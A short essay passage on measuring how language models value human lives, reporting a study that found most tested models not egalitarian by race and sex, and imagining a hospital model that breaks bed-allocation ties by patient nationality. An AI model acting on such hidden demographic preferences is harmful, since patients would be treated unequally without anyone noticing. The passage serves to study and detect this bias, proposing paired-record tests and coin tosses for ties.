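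Arctotherium later used a similar method in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* to compare how models value lives by race and sex. Of the models tested, only Grok 4 Fast was approximately egalitarian on both. Because the method was similar, these results may also depend on the wording and on whether the model can answer that two groups matter equally.

Even if these preferences depend on the wording, they could affect people's lives. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to decide which of two patients gets the last bed. The model has to choose one, so a preference that only breaks ties could decide every tie in favor of patients of one nationality. The hospital could detect this by giving the model pairs of medical records that differ only in the patient's nationality. When two patients' needs are equally urgent, it could toss a coin instead of asking the model.
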